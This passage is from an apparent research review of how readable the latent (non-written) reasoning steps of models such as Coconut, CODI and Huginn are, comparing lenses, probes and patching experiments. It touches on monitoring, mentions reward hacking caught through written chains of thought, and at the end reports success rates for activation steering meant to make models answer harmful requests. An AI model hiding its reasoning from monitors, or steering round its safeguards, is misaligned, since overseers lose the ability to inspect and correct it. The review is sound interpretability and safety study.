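To check that the test was not too easy, Dilgren and Wiegreffe also searched for five random traces from other problems with the same number of steps. They found at least one of the five in only 2% to 8% of cases. This rules out top-ten lists that contain almost any number, but a trace from another problem usually involves quite different numbers. A harder control would combine the question's own numbers in the wrong way. In Carmen's problem, the lists also contain 80, at position 3. With the question's numbers allowed, the search would accept the nonsensical trace 10 × 8 = 80, 80 −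 10 = 70.

The argument relies heavily on a contrast between right and wrong answers. When the models answered wrongly, the search found a gold trace only 24% to 36% of the time. In one case where it did, the problem asks how much money Bailey started with if she receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100. Coconut on GPT-2 calculated 5 × 8 = 40 but answered 140, apparently adding 40 to 100 instead of subtracting it. The correct answer, 60, ranked sixth at the answer position, so the search counted the gold trace as present even though another trace ranked higher.

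The procedure itself creates part of this contrast. For a wrong answer, the search can start only if the correct answer is among the top ten tokens at the answer position, which was true of 46.5% of wrong answers for Coconut on GPT-2. If we count only those problems, the success rate for wrong answers rises from 36% to about 77%, much closer to the 93% for correct answers. For CODI on GPT-2, the same calculation raises the rate from 24% to about 48%, compared with 71% for correct answers.

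Success also falls as problems get longer. The number of correctly answered problems is in brackets:

| Steps in the solution | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 90% (10) | 99% (187) | 95% (143) | 79% (47) | 38% (13) |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 69% (13) | 85% (222) | 73% (172) | 50% (88) | 20% (20) |

Some decline is inevitable because the search fails if it misses even one number. If it found each intermediate value 99% of the time, independently of the others, it would recover about 96% of five-step traces. For Coconut it recovered 38%, although that is only 5 problems out of 13. Dilgren and Wiegreffe attribute the decline to the models' limited ability to maintain long traces. For Coconut on GPT-2, part of the reason may be that the training schedule stops at six latent steps, so a solution with more than three equations gets fewer than the usual two latent steps per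 equation.

### Building a trace without knowing it in advance

Gold traces exist only in benchmarks, and a model that answers wrongly may not have followed the gold trace. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore developed a second method, forward chaining, which proposes steps from the latent states themselves and then tests them.

At each position, the method takes the highest-ranked whole number and treats it as the result of a calculation. It lists the ways to reach that number by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing numbers from the question, earlier results or a preceding latent step. It tests each proposed calculation three times by changing a number in the question, running the model again and checking whether the result changes as the calculation predicts. Finally, it works back from the model's answer and links the steps that lead to it.

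In one example, Ali has 22 medals, Izzy has 5 fewer, and the total number of medals awarded is 10 times their combined count. With CODI on Llama, the highest-ranked number at position 2 is 17, which could come from 22 − 5 or from 5 + 22 − 10. When 22 is changed to 23, both calculations predict 18, and the model produced 18, so this test doesn't distinguish them. When 5 is changed to 6, 22 − 6 gives 16 and 6 + 22 − 10 gives 18, and the model produced 16. The calculation 22 − 5 passed all three of its tests, and 5 + 22 − 10 passed one.

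Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied this method to 460 problems, about a third of the original test set. Each number had to be a single token and appear only once in the problem, so that it was clear which number to change. For Coconut on GPT-2, the method found a complete trace for 93% of correct answers if each step had to pass at least one test, 84% if it had to pass two, and 67% if it had to pass all three. The rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers, which the researchers take as a sign that the model skips steps when it goes wrong.

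The 93% is probably too high, because with a threshold of one test the method could have accepted 5 + 22 − 10. But the strictest threshold can reject correct traces, because the model may make a mistake after the question changes. In the medals problem, the final step, 39 × 10 = 390, passed only two of its three tests, so the trace fails at that threshold even though it matches the gold trace.

A verified trace may also differ from the route the model took. In the same example, 39 was the highest-ranked number at position 1, before 17 appeared. The method ignored it there because it could not build 39 from the numbers available. When 22 became 23, the number at position 1 became 41, which is the correct new total for Ali and Izzy. The verified trace implies that the model calculated Izzy's share first, but the model may have reached the total without doing so.

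The results also depend on the model. Moving from GPT-2 to Llama changed CODI's success rate by at most 8 points but lowered Coconut's by up to 49. Coconut on Llama also needed only 23% of its latent steps, and its accuracy was 35.7%, not much higher than the 30.1% of a Llama model trained to answer directly. If it does little of its reasoning in the latent steps, there may be less there to find. Dilgren and Wiegreffe call the four models "moderately interpretable" on this evidence, a more cautious description than the backward search alone might suggest.

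### Storing and calculating in alternate steps

If latent reasoning follows a regular procedure, we might also expect different steps to do different jobs. *Scratchpad Thinking* (2025) reports this pattern in CODI, using probes, activation patching and other interventions, along with an analysis of which earlier positions each step attends to. Even-numbered steps appear to store numbers and odd-numbered steps to operate on them. Interfering with numerical features does the most damage at even steps, and accuracy jumps after odd steps when the model is forced to answer early.

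Informal replications on forums broadly agree. *Latent Reasoning Sprint 1* found intermediate answers most often at steps 2 and 4. *Latent Reasoning Sprint 2* detected final answers most often at the same two steps, whether it counted only the top token or up to the top ten. Its linear probe, trained to distinguish intermediate from final answers, responded most strongly at steps 3 and 5. *neverix's Shortform* describes the same alternation, but neverix thinks the neat match between the tokens a step attends to and the numbers it needs must be specific to simple arithmetic.

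Dilgren and Wiegreffe saw a similar pattern in CODI on GPT-2, but not in Coconut. They also found no clear alternation between calculating and non-calculating steps in CODI on Llama.

If the account is right for CODI, it also suggests that vocabulary projections show what the model has stored but give little indication of what happens in between. In a problem about the price of yogurt that Dilgren and Wiegreffe decoded, the intermediate results 60 and 15 rank first at even positions, while positions 1 and 5 mostly return symbols such as ">>". Signs such as + and × rarely appear at any position. The backward search ignores them, and forward chaining tries all four operations until one fits.

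### Comparing latent and written steps

*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (June 2026) applies Coconut and CODI to larger models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. For each written step, the researchers matched an equivalent model's final-layer state at the end of the step with the average of a short block of latent states. They chose the block by a rule of thumb because nobody knows exactly which latent states correspond to which written step.

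They then trained a linear map to turn the latent average into the written state. Applying the map raised the cosine similarity between the two by 0.61. When they applied the model's output step to the latent average, the top token matched the written step 38% of the time. They conclude that the latent states are compressed but faithful encodings of the reasoning.

Both figures are weaker evidence than they sound. The two sets of states occupy different regions before the mapping, so a map could gain a lot of similarity by moving every latent state towards the average written one. Training the map on mismatched pairs would show how much of the 0.61 comes from this. The paper compares the 38% only with random guessing, which is easy to beat when the vocabulary has many thousands of tokens. Always guessing a token that is common in written steps would have been a harder baseline.

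The paper also changed the latent states and recorded how often the final answer changed:

| Intervention | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Remove all latent states | 10.7% |
| Keep only the first | 8.7% |
| Adjust an early state using a gradient step towards the correct answer | 24.1% |
| Replace all latent states with those from another problem | 2.5% |
| Replace the written steps with those from another problem | 95.0% |

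*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* treats these results as evidence that latent states play a causal role. The gradient result shows that they can influence the answer. But nearly 90% of answers stayed the same when every latent state was removed, and the contrast between 2.5% and 95.0% suggests that the models depend far less on their latent steps than on written ones. If so, a close match between latent and written steps would be only weak evidence about how the model reaches its answers, as with the logic puzzles.

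Another experiment uses the linear map to nudge latent states towards their written counterparts while the model is running. Accuracy rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points in all 24 combinations of model, design and benchmark. The gains are small, but their consistency is easier to explain if the map captures something the models use.

### Why 7–35% is not the unread share

When the backward search can use the numbers in the question, it fails on 7% to 35% of correct answers, depending on the model. These figures count whole problems, so the share of latent reasoning left unread could be much higher or lower.

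If a readout tool recovered two of the three intermediate values in every four-step problem, its trace recovery would be 0%. If it recovered every gold trace but missed a shortcut that the model used, its trace recovery would be 100%.

Sometimes the search fails because the gold trace isn't in the latent reasoning. In one problem, Bo has 40 crabs, Monic has 4 fewer than Bo, and Rani has 10 more than Monic. The gold trace adds 36 and 40 to get 76, then adds 46. Coconut on GPT-2 seems to have added all three numbers at once, so it never needed 76. The list of alternative traces doesn't include this solution because every trace on it has the same number of steps as the gold trace.

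In other cases a value may be present in a form that the search doesn't recognise. One gold trace has 30/100 for 30%, but the latent states contain only 30. Another problem should produce 21, but the closest matches in the projection are 210 and 2100. Dilgren and Wiegreffe can't tell whether the model stored 21 in a way that the projection garbled or went straight to the final step. The search may also miss values because it covers only the top ten tokens. For three of the models, those ten usually include at least 90% of the probability, but for CODI on Llama it takes the top 5,000 to reach that level.

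Dilgren and Wiegreffe argue from such cases that their results are a lower bound on how interpretable the models are, and that better methods would recover more. This seems right for the failures they examined. But they give examples of each kind of failure without counting how many of the missing traces it explains. And the results are a lower bound only if the traces the search finds are the ones the model followed.

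The models may not use the traces that the search finds. The search can match numbers that play no part in the answer, as the false trace through 80 illustrates. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* changed one latent step at a time in Coconut and CODI and found that some steps have much more influence than others, so an intermediate value could be easy to read at a step that hardly affects the result. Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe their evidence as correlational and don't claim that the models use the traces. Forward chaining doesn't settle this either, because it changes the question, which can alter both the decoded number and the answer even if neither depends on the other. Activation patching provides more direct evidence, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite a patching study on CODI in which the intermediate results did matter for performance.

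They see the decoded traces as plausible hypotheses about how a model reached its answer. They point out that written chains of thought aren't always faithful to a model's reasoning either, but have still helped researchers notice reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Decoded traces could be similarly useful without being complete.

### Training on written steps

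Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that their encouraging results may be an artefact of how Coconut and CODI are trained. Both learn from gold traces, so it would not be surprising if their latent states contained the numbers in those traces, in a form close to the one the models use to write them.

A natural test would be to train the same models without written traces and repeat the search. This is difficult for Coconut because GPT-2 trained without the staged schedule did no better than when it answered directly, so there is no useful latent reasoning to decode. Dilgren and Wiegreffe think that vocabulary projections may not work on models less closely tied to natural language, such as those that learn latent reasoning during pretraining.

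## The case that current tools miss much of it

Dilgren and Wiegreffe's warning applies to Huginn, which learned to use its loop during ordinary pretraining. If Coconut and CODI are readable mainly because they learned from written steps, Huginn should be harder to read, and so far it has been. Experiments on other models have also failed to find steps that a problem seems to require.

A step missing from a tool's readout counts toward the unread share only if the model computed it and the tool failed to recover it. The step may instead be absent, because the model never computed it and perhaps got the answer wrong as a result, or unnecessary, because the model reached the answer by another route.

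### Following a sum through Huginn's loops

Lu and colleagues gave Huginn arithmetic questions with three one-digit numbers, such as "What is (9 + 8) * 2?" They used a system message and four examples to get the model to reply with the answer alone, so any working had to happen internally. With 16 loops, each question passed through 68 layers, and they decoded the state after each layer.

Huginn's loop has four layers, R1 to R4, and whether a state is readable depends on both the layer and the lens. On 100 questions, Lu and colleagues counted how many of the top five tokens could begin a whole number. With the logit lens, a large share could after R1, R2 and R3, but almost none could after R4. With the coda lens, which applies the model's closing layers first, nearly all could after R4 and almost none after R1 or R2. For one state after R1, the logit lens returned 5, 3 and 1, while the coda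 lens returned words such as "answer" and "clarification". Lu and colleagues suggest that R4 differs because its output has to serve both the next pass through the loop and the closing layers.

The numbers are probably present after R4, but the logit lens fails to recover them. However, the coda lens contains two full layers and may do some of the calculation itself.

The main experiment checks the order in which the steps appear. If a model works through 2 × 3 + 1 step by step, 6 should rise in the rankings before 7. Lu and colleagues tracked the intermediate and final results on 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly, using each lens at the layer where it worked best. Both results rose quickly in the first few loops, with the final result generally ahead. In most examples the two swapped places at around the sixth loop. The model could be revising its answer in light of the intermediate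 result, but the researchers leave the question open.

These results don't show that Huginn's steps are hidden. Huginn answered only 19% of the 2,000 questions correctly, and the 67 are the correctly answered questions in which every result is a single digit. It may recall the answers to such small sums without needing the intermediate value. Each loop also has four layers, which might be enough to perform both operations. One reading per loop would then be too coarse to show which came first.

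On harder problems, the latent steps may be absent. When Huginn has to answer GSM8k problems directly, its accuracy is 3.1% with 4 loops and 4.9% with 32, and further loops up to 256 don't help. With written reasoning, it scores 24.9% under strict marking and 38.1% under lenient marking. A model that gets 95% of problems wrong may not be doing much latent reasoning for a readout tool to miss. Lu and colleagues don't rule out that such reasoning exists but is too subtle or too distributed for their tools to detect. Their study is only weak evidence about how much reasoning goes unread, though it is good evidence that the choice of readout tool matters.

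### Counting the misses in polynomial iteration

It is easier to interpret a miss when the task fixes every intermediate value in advance. Liang and Pan's chains of modular arithmetic do this. Each problem starts with s₁ = x₁ and then repeats one rule:

sₜ = sₜ₋₁ · xₜ + 1 (mod 50)

"Mod 50" means the remainder after division by 50. With the inputs 6, 9 and 7, the second state is 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, which becomes 5, and the answer is 5 × 7 + 1 = 36. This problem has two hops and one intermediate state, and a problem with n hops has n − 1 intermediate states, s₂ to sₙ. The CODI model has three layers and six latent steps, and its teacher writes out every state.

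At two hops, s₂ is readable throughout the latent phase. The logit lens gives it an average probability of between 0.36 and 0.71, depending on the step, and linear probes recover it with near certainty. At three hops, Liang and Pan found both intermediate states in most training runs and only s₃ in the others. At four or more hops, only sₙ is reliably readable, sometimes along with the state before it. In a seven-hop problem, for instance, s₆ is readable in the early latent steps and s₇ in the later ones, but s₂ to s₅ are never readable.

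The longest problems have 31 hops and therefore 30 intermediate states. The tools recover one or two of them. If every state were a required step, the tools would be missing 93–97% of the reasoning.

That figure would be badly misleading, because most of those states have no effect on the answer. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50 can only give 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40, so any two states that differ by 5 become identical. Multiplying by 25 preserves only whether the state was odd or even. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 share a factor with 50 and merge states in this way. Once the multipliers that follow a state have a product divisible by 50, the state no longer affects the answer. Reaching such a product takes about ten multipliers on average, counting back from the end of the chain. In a 31-hop problem, a model can therefore usually skip the first 20 or so states without changing its answer.

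Liang and Pan attribute the missing states to this shortcut, and their patching results support that explanation. When they corrupted one input and then restored latent states from a clean run, accuracy generally recovered more if the corrupted input came late in the chain.

But the shortcut doesn't explain everything, because several of the last ten states usually do matter and the tools still find only one or two. The model might compute sₙ by, for example, multiplying the last few inputs together before bringing in an earlier state. Such products are not in the gold trace, and Liang and Pan trained their probes only on inputs, states and answers. The tools may therefore be missing some of the necessary computation, but the experiment can't show how much.

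A prime modulus removes the shortcut. No multiplier then merges states, so every earlier state continues to matter. With a modulus of 41, sₙ is no longer readable in the latent steps of long problems, and even two-hop problems show no reliable intermediate state. Accuracy falls too. The following figures combine problems of all lengths up to 32 inputs:

| Modulus | Model that writes its steps | CODI | Model that answers directly |
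|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (prime) | 100.0% | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| 43 (prime) | 28.7% | 8.6% | 5.3% |
| 47 (prime) | 90.9% | 8.3% | 2.1% |
| 46 | 93.6% | 16.7% | 5.9% |
| 48 | 100.0% | 91.1% | 45.6% |
| 50 | 100.0% | 44.0% | 25.8% |

CODI has mostly failed to learn the task with a prime modulus, so the states that readout tools fail to find are probably absent. The evidence for unread reasoning would be much stronger if a model answered accurately with a prime modulus but nobody could decode its states.

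Liang and Pan also checked whether the pattern is specific to modular arithmetic. They replaced the multiplications with eight random lookup tables that map each of 50 states to a next state. Some tables merge states and others keep them distinct. At seven and nine hops, the last intermediate state was readable if some tables merged states, but not if all of them kept states distinct. At two to four hops, every intermediate state was readable in both cases. The short problems are evidence for readability, because a model that has to preserve every distinction can't skip a state without losing information.

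### Dots in place of reasoning

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) come closer to showing reasoning that a model needs but that goes unread. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, they trained small Llama-style models to write a row of dots before answering. The dots contain no information about the problem, but each one gives the model another position at which to compute.

The task, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three entries in a list add up to zero in every digit position, counting only the last digit of each sum. For the list 15, 75, 22, 13 the answer is yes, because the last three entries have first digits 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and second digits 5 + 2 + 3 = 10. With twelve entries of three digits each, models that wrote dots before answering scored 100%, while models that answered immediately scored 66%, which Pfau and colleagues describe as near random.

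"Let's Think Dot by Dot" checked that a trained model was using the dots it produced in place of written reasoning by freezing the model and retraining only its last attention layer to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. A control model that had learned an easier version of the task needed only 2% of the dots to reach 100% accuracy. The states at the dots therefore seem to hold results that the harder problems need and that don't appear in the text.

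However, this shows only that the text is uninformative. In *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Bharadwaj (2024) used the logit lens to decode the latent states of a similar model. The first two of its four layers mostly yielded numbers like those in a written solution. Dots began to replace these numbers at the third layer. At the fourth, a dot ranked first, and the second-ranked token was often a number from the hidden steps. Bharadwaj concluded that the model does the calculation early and then overwrites it with dots.

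He also changed how the model generates text. Whenever a dot ranked first, the program picked the highest-ranked token that wasn't a dot and passed it to the next position. The model then produced readable chains of steps without losing accuracy on the final answer.

This second result is weaker than it looks. Half of the training examples contained written steps, so the model had already learned to produce them. Once the program has replaced the first few dots with numbers, the model may be writing an ordinary solution, in which case the steps are newly generated and don't show what happened at the dots.

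The layer-by-layer readings avoid this problem, but the model Bharadwaj studied may not have needed the dots. He used lists of seven entries, and Pfau and colleagues had found that models can solve lists of six without any dots. A better test would use lists of twelve entries, leave the dots in place, decode the states, and count how many of the sums needed for each problem appear among the top-ranked tokens. Neither study makes that count, so although the hidden work is necessary and appears to be present at twelve entries, it is still unknown whether a simple readout tool would fail to recover it.

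### A trained lens on CODI

The Huginn and polynomial studies both include states that one readout tool decodes better than another. Two informal 2026 forum posts by one author report something similar for CODI on Llama-3.2-1B. The author trained a tuned lens on 500 GSM8k examples and compared it with the logit lens.

In one post's decoding of the team problem, the logit lens showed the intermediate values 8 and 16 at the latent steps, but not the number the author gives as the answer. The tuned lens showed that number at steps 1, 3 and 5. Across a larger set of problems, the tuned lens also detected final answers more often than the other lenses compared.

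The post gives 10 as the answer to the team problem, but the correct answer is 24. If 10 was the model's wrong answer, the result is interesting because the trained lens revealed an error that the logit lens missed. If the model answered something else, the trained lens found a number with no known role in the calculation.

The results also depend heavily on the lens's training data. The most successful lens was trained on ordinary text positions. Lenses trained on CODI's latent states did worse, apparently because they overfitted. One of these, trained on steps 1, 3 and 5, also found the 10, but a version trained only on steps 3 and 5 did not. The lens trained on all three steps returned numbers even at the position before latent reasoning begins, so it may simply be biased towards numbers. One could test this by counting how often a lens returns 10 for problems in which 10 plays no part.

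The second post reports that "Therefore" starts to appear among the top-ranked tokens after step 3 and becomes more common up to step 6. The author suspects that it marks where the model moves to a conclusion. Dilgren and Wiegreffe search only for numbers, so they would miss such content even when the lens displays it.

The posts are exploratory, and one worked example can't support an estimate. Still, they are a reason not to conclude that a value is absent just because the logit lens fails to recover it.

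### Several paths in one state

A readout tool can also find a correct value and still miss most of what a state contains. Hao and colleagues proposed that a Coconut state can hold several possible next steps in superposition, with one vector representing all of them at once. The model could then explore many branches in parallel, as in breadth-first search, and settle on one only at the end.

Suppose a logic puzzle states that Alex is a lorpus, and that every lorpus is both a wumpus and a zumpus. The next latent state might give "wumpus" a probability of 0.5 and "zumpus" 0.4. A tool that reads only the top token would return "wumpus" and miss "zumpus". If this happened at every step, the decoded trace would look like a single line of reasoning, and could be the wrong one if the answer lies on the zumpus branch.

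The top ten tokens reveal both categories but don't show which paths the model is following. If two successive steps each show two categories, the lists are compatible with up to four paths. A backward search for the gold trace would succeed as long as the right categories were somewhere in the lists, so it might count a path as followed when the model had only kept it as an option. Superposition would make top-token readings miss content, while searches through longer lists could overstate how well we understand the reasoning.

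Dilgren and Wiegreffe's early-stopping tests suggest that the latent steps, and so any search in them, are unnecessary for the logic puzzles that inspired the idea. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, therefore tested the claim on GSM8k, where Coconut on GPT-2 does depend on its latent steps.

They first had to change how Coconut learns. The standard version tends to jump straight to the answer if it has fewer latent steps than usual. Mixing examples from earlier training stages into later ones fixed this and raised accuracy from 34.1% to 41.1%. The researchers could then let the model take a few latent steps, have it write out the rest of the solution 100 times with random sampling, and count the different continuations. For comparison, they fixed the first few steps of a written solution and sampled the rest in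 the same way. The average number of distinct results per problem was:

| Steps before sampling | Next steps after latent reasoning | Next steps after written reasoning | Final answers after latent reasoning | Final answers after written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.8 | 3.7 | 28.4 | 9.3 |
| 3 | 20.0 | 2.7 | 21.8 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 15.8 | 1.3 | 15.8 | 1.4 |

Latent states leave more possibilities open than written steps do, and a top-token reading would miss nearly all of them. But the variety doesn't show that the model is exploring each one, because a vague or noisy state would also lead to many different guesses. After one latent step, at least one of the 100 samples was correct for 82% of problems, compared with 62% after one written step. However, a model that gives 28 different answers has more chances to be right by luck. When Cui and colleagues took the most common answer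 instead, both methods scored 44% after one step. After five steps, latent reasoning scored 39% and written reasoning scored 44%.

Cui and colleagues also argue that a true breadth-first search would accumulate possibilities as it went deeper, but the number of distinct final answers fell with each additional latent step. They conclude that the model prunes its options early. This reading seems fair, but arithmetic problems don't branch the way the logic puzzles do, so they may be a poor place to look for a search.

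### Models without a written teacher

The broadest argument that current tools miss much latent reasoning is about models that researchers have barely begun to decode. Coconut and CODI both learn their latent steps from written solutions, which may lead them to store a number such as 8 in a form that a vocabulary projection can detect.

Models that learn latent reasoning in pretraining, or through reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers, have no such guide. They can encode 8 in any way that later steps can use. They might spread the value over several states, store it in a nonlinear form, or combine it with other quantities that have no name. If so, success at reading Coconut and CODI would be weak evidence that the same tools can read these models.

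The difference may not be so stark. Reinforcement learning would usually start with a model that has already learned from text and whose layers work well with token-like states, so training might not move them far from that format. A failure to read such a model also wouldn't prove that the tools had missed something, because the model could simply not be reasoning in steps. Huginn illustrates this difficulty, since it is the only model here whose latent reasoning comes from pretraining, and it does badly on problems that would require several steps.

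Dilgren and Wiegreffe leave the question to future work, but Liang and Pan's experiments bear on it. On 31-hop problems, they removed parts of CODI's training loss. The last intermediate state was still readable without the distillation term, which pulls the student's state towards the teacher's. It was no longer readable when they also removed the loss on the teacher's written steps. They conclude that learning to write the steps produces the readable state. The argument predicts this result, but another explanation is that a model trained on answers alone never learns to compute the state. Comparing the accuracy of the two versions would help separate these explanations.

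The dot experiments point towards an absence of hidden reasoning. When Pfau and colleagues trained models on dots alone, with no written steps in the data, accuracy on 14-entry lists stayed at about 71%, no better than answering immediately. Models did learn to use the dots when the training data also included solutions that listed the sum of each pair of entries, which the models could compute in parallel. When later steps in the solutions depended on earlier results, the skill didn't carry over to the dots in eight of nine runs. In these small models, hidden reasoning didn't develop unless the training data included suitable written reasoning.

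Cui and colleagues provide a comparison of degree. They regard Coconut and CODI as weakly supervised, because neither method gives each latent state its own target. Two other methods do. SIM-CoT trains the model so that a decoder can reconstruct a written step from each latent state, and CoLaR trains latent states to match averages of several consecutive token representations. If looser supervision lets states hold more than one possibility, sampled answers should vary more under Coconut and CODI. The average number of distinct final answers in 100 samples was:

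| Base model | Coconut (modified) | CODI | SIM-CoT | CoLaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 15.8 | 13.0 | 13.6 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.0 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 7.6 |

Cui and colleagues see a trade-off in which stronger supervision makes models rely more on their latent steps but reduces the range of alternatives. But the GPT-2 results depend mostly on CoLaR, and on Llama both strongly supervised methods produced more variety than CODI. All four methods also use written solutions, so the comparison can't show what happens without them.

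The clearest counterexample is an ordinary transformer that Liang and Pan trained on polynomial iteration as a baseline, using only final answers and no written or latent steps. In a three-layer version, the logit lens still recovered the full sequence of intermediate states on five-hop problems, each at the position of the next input. A model can evidently develop readable intermediate values without being trained on written steps. In a five-layer version, the sequence almost disappeared. If the deeper model is just as accurate, it either computes the answer another way or stores the states in a form the logit lens can't read. If it is less accurate, it may never have computed the intermediate states.

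## Does the unread remainder affect the answer?

Suppose the logit lens finds 8 and 16 in the latent states for the team problem. The states almost certainly contain more than these numbers, and a search for the gold trace can't show whether the rest affects the answer. It could be noise, remnants of the question's wording, or something the model needs to get from 16 to 24.

A more direct test is substitution, in which the researcher keeps only what the readout tool appears to have recovered, discards the rest of the state, and checks whether the model still answers correctly. If it does, the unread remainder wasn't necessary for the answer, however many bits it contained. If accuracy falls sharply, the tool missed information the answer depends on, even if it decoded the whole gold trace.

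To build a state that represents only the value 8, researchers can average the states from many problems in which the value was 8. Details that differ between the problems mostly cancel out, but anything the problems have in common remains.

### Replacing latent vectors in CODI

The fullest test of this kind comes from a short December 2025 research project on CODI. The researchers trained CODI on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with six latent steps. They wrote 20 templates for three-step word problems, including the team problem, and filled them with numbers from 1 to 10. Most of their results come from 1,000 such prompts.

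They first measured how much the latent steps contribute. Shen and colleagues had compared CODI with a separate model that learned only to answer directly. That comparison may flatter the latent steps, because CODI also learns from written solutions and could benefit from them without using its latent steps at all. The researchers therefore trained a single model that can answer directly, after written steps or after latent steps. Its accuracy was:

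| Test set | Direct answer | Written steps | Latent steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k | 36.72% | 42.10% | 41.60% |
| MultiArith | 67.78% | 80.37% | 83.33% |
| SVAMP | 45.77% | 48.50% | 48.50% |
| CommonsenseQA | 67.19% | 64.78% | 66.94% |

On GSM8k, the latent steps add about 5 points of accuracy. Without these steps, the same weights still reach 88% of the accuracy they reach with them, so most correct answers may not depend on anything in the latent states. The gain is much larger on MultiArith, a set of simpler arithmetic problems, and absent on CommonsenseQA. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found no clear gain for their own Llama-based CODI model, so the benefit may also depend on details of the training.

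On the template problems, the logit lens showed the first intermediate value in the third latent vector and the second value in the fifth. If the first vector counted is the one at the opening marker, these are steps 2 and 4, where other studies of CODI also found stored values.

The researchers then overwrote one latent vector at a time, using ten combinations of numbers in the 20 templates. They tried three replacements: an average over other prompts with the same intermediate values, an average over prompts with different values, and a random vector. The same-value average left accuracy unchanged. The different-value average clearly lowered accuracy at the third and fifth vectors but not at the others. Even random vectors did not lower accuracy at the last two positions.

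The same-value result is the one that bears on the unread remainder, because averaging removed much of the information specific to each problem and the model did just as well without it.

However, the averages may retain more than the intermediate values. There were only ten combinations of numbers, so many of the prompts in an average probably shared the question's original numbers too. Any two versions of the team problem with intermediate values of 8 and 16 also have the same answer, 24. If the vectors encoded 24 in a form that the logit lens can't read, that information would survive the averaging. This is a real possibility because the tuned lens experiments on CODI detected final answers in the latent steps.

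A further experiment helps to show whether the fifth vector carries the second value or the whole answer. The researchers replaced this vector with an average for a different second value and counted how often the model gave the answer that the new value implies. In the team problem, replacing 16 with 18 should give 26, but if the vector carried the whole answer from a problem with 9 members, the model should give 27.

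Without patching, the model almost never gave the implied answer. Patching in an average vector made it give that answer much more often, whether the average came from the same template or from others, and a random vector had a much weaker effect. The model clearly uses the stored value, although patching didn't change its answer often. The researchers note that they changed only one vector, while the question still supported the original answer.

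### Testing whether the values are sufficient

To remove the influence of the question, the researchers averaged the model's activations over 50 versions of each template with different numbers. This preserved the structure of the team problem but blurred out the 3, 5 and 2. The model then almost never answered correctly. Next, they supplied latent vectors from normal runs:

| Question | Latent vectors | Accuracy |
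|---|---|---|
| Numbers averaged out | Original | About 20% |
| Numbers averaged out | Average over other prompts with the same values | About 20% |
| Numbers averaged out | Average over prompts with different values | No recovery |
| Intact | Original | 55% |

To compute the effect ratio for these results, we treat the same-value averages as the reader's output. With the numbers averaged out, the original vectors and the averages both raise accuracy from almost 0 to about 20%, so the ratio is about 100%. By this measure, the intermediate values account for everything that the latent vectors can contribute on their own.

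Measured against the model's normal accuracy instead, the averages restore only 20/55, or 36%. The original vectors, with all their content intact, don't restore the other 64% either, so it is not an estimate of unread latent content. Much of it probably comes from information the model takes directly from the question.

Some of it could still involve latent content that works only together with the question. For example, a latent vector might indicate which number in the question to use next. This test would miss that information, because it would be useless once the numbers had been averaged out. The information would still be part of the reasoning, and the logit lens might not show it either.

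The 100% is also less precise than it looks. If each accuracy figure comes from 1,000 independent prompts, sampling error alone could hide a difference of about 3.5 points between the two kinds of vector, which is nearly a fifth of the effect. Prompts that share a template aren't fully independent, so the uncertainty could be larger.

Accuracy has another weakness as a measure, because the model gets 45% of the template problems wrong even when the question is intact. The logit lens gave high probabilities to the correct intermediate values even on these problems. Someone who read 8 and 16 in the team problem would expect the model to answer 24 and have no warning of a mistake. A stricter test would check whether the substituted vectors reproduce the model's own answers, including the wrong ones.

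The researchers are cautious about how far their result extends. Their templates always had two intermediate values, which they knew in advance, so they could choose what to average over. In an unfamiliar problem, nobody would know which values to preserve. Their test shows only that, in this CODI model and on these templates, there is no sign that the latent vectors contribute much beyond the two values when the question's numbers are unavailable.

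### Removing, swapping and steering latent steps

Other causal studies cover more models and tasks, but they don't separate the readable part of a state from the rest. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* replaced one latent step at a time with zeros and counted how many answers changed. On GSM8K, around 10–20% or more changed for several models, and on CommonsenseQA it was mostly below 10%. Coconut was generally more sensitive than CODI on the same base model, and stronger base models were less sensitive.

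These counts include answers that changed from wrong to right. They measure how much a whole step matters, but not which part of it matters. Estimating the unread share would also require a run in which the step contained only the decoded value. If zeroing a step changed 20% of answers and keeping only the decoded value changed 5%, the unread remainder would account for about a quarter of the step's effect.

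Liang and Pan ran a more specific test on their CODI model for modular arithmetic. They paired two-hop problems that have the same last input but different intermediate states, so transferring the intermediate state from problem B to problem A should produce B's answer. They then swapped the latent state at one position at a time:

| Position of the swap | A's answer changed | Changed to B's answer |
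|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 98.7% | 90.1% |
| Latent step 1 | 97.5% | 80.1% |
| Latent step 2 | 91.0% | 71.5% |

By step 5, only 0.5% of answers changed to B's, although the intermediate value was still decodable there.

At step 2, about 20% of answers changed to something other than B's answer. The swap might have mixed two incompatible calculations, or transferred other content that the model uses. Liang and Pan replaced the whole state, so their results can't distinguish these explanations. Repeating the swap with a state averaged over problems that share B's intermediate value would help to separate them.

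Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, reached a much more negative conclusion about Coconut. They trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to use five latent steps, then swapped these steps among 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Llama 3 8B scored 60.9% before the swap and 61.0% after. When they swapped written steps instead, accuracy fell from 62.8% to 43.4%.

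They also tried to steer the models into answering harmful requests. They trained probes to distinguish harmful from harmless instructions and used these to alter the vectors at the written steps, at the latent steps or at all generated tokens. The intended change occurred in the following share of cases:

| Model | Written steps | Latent steps | All tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 50.0% | 5.0% | 100% |
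| Llama 2 7B | 57.9% | 0% | 100% |
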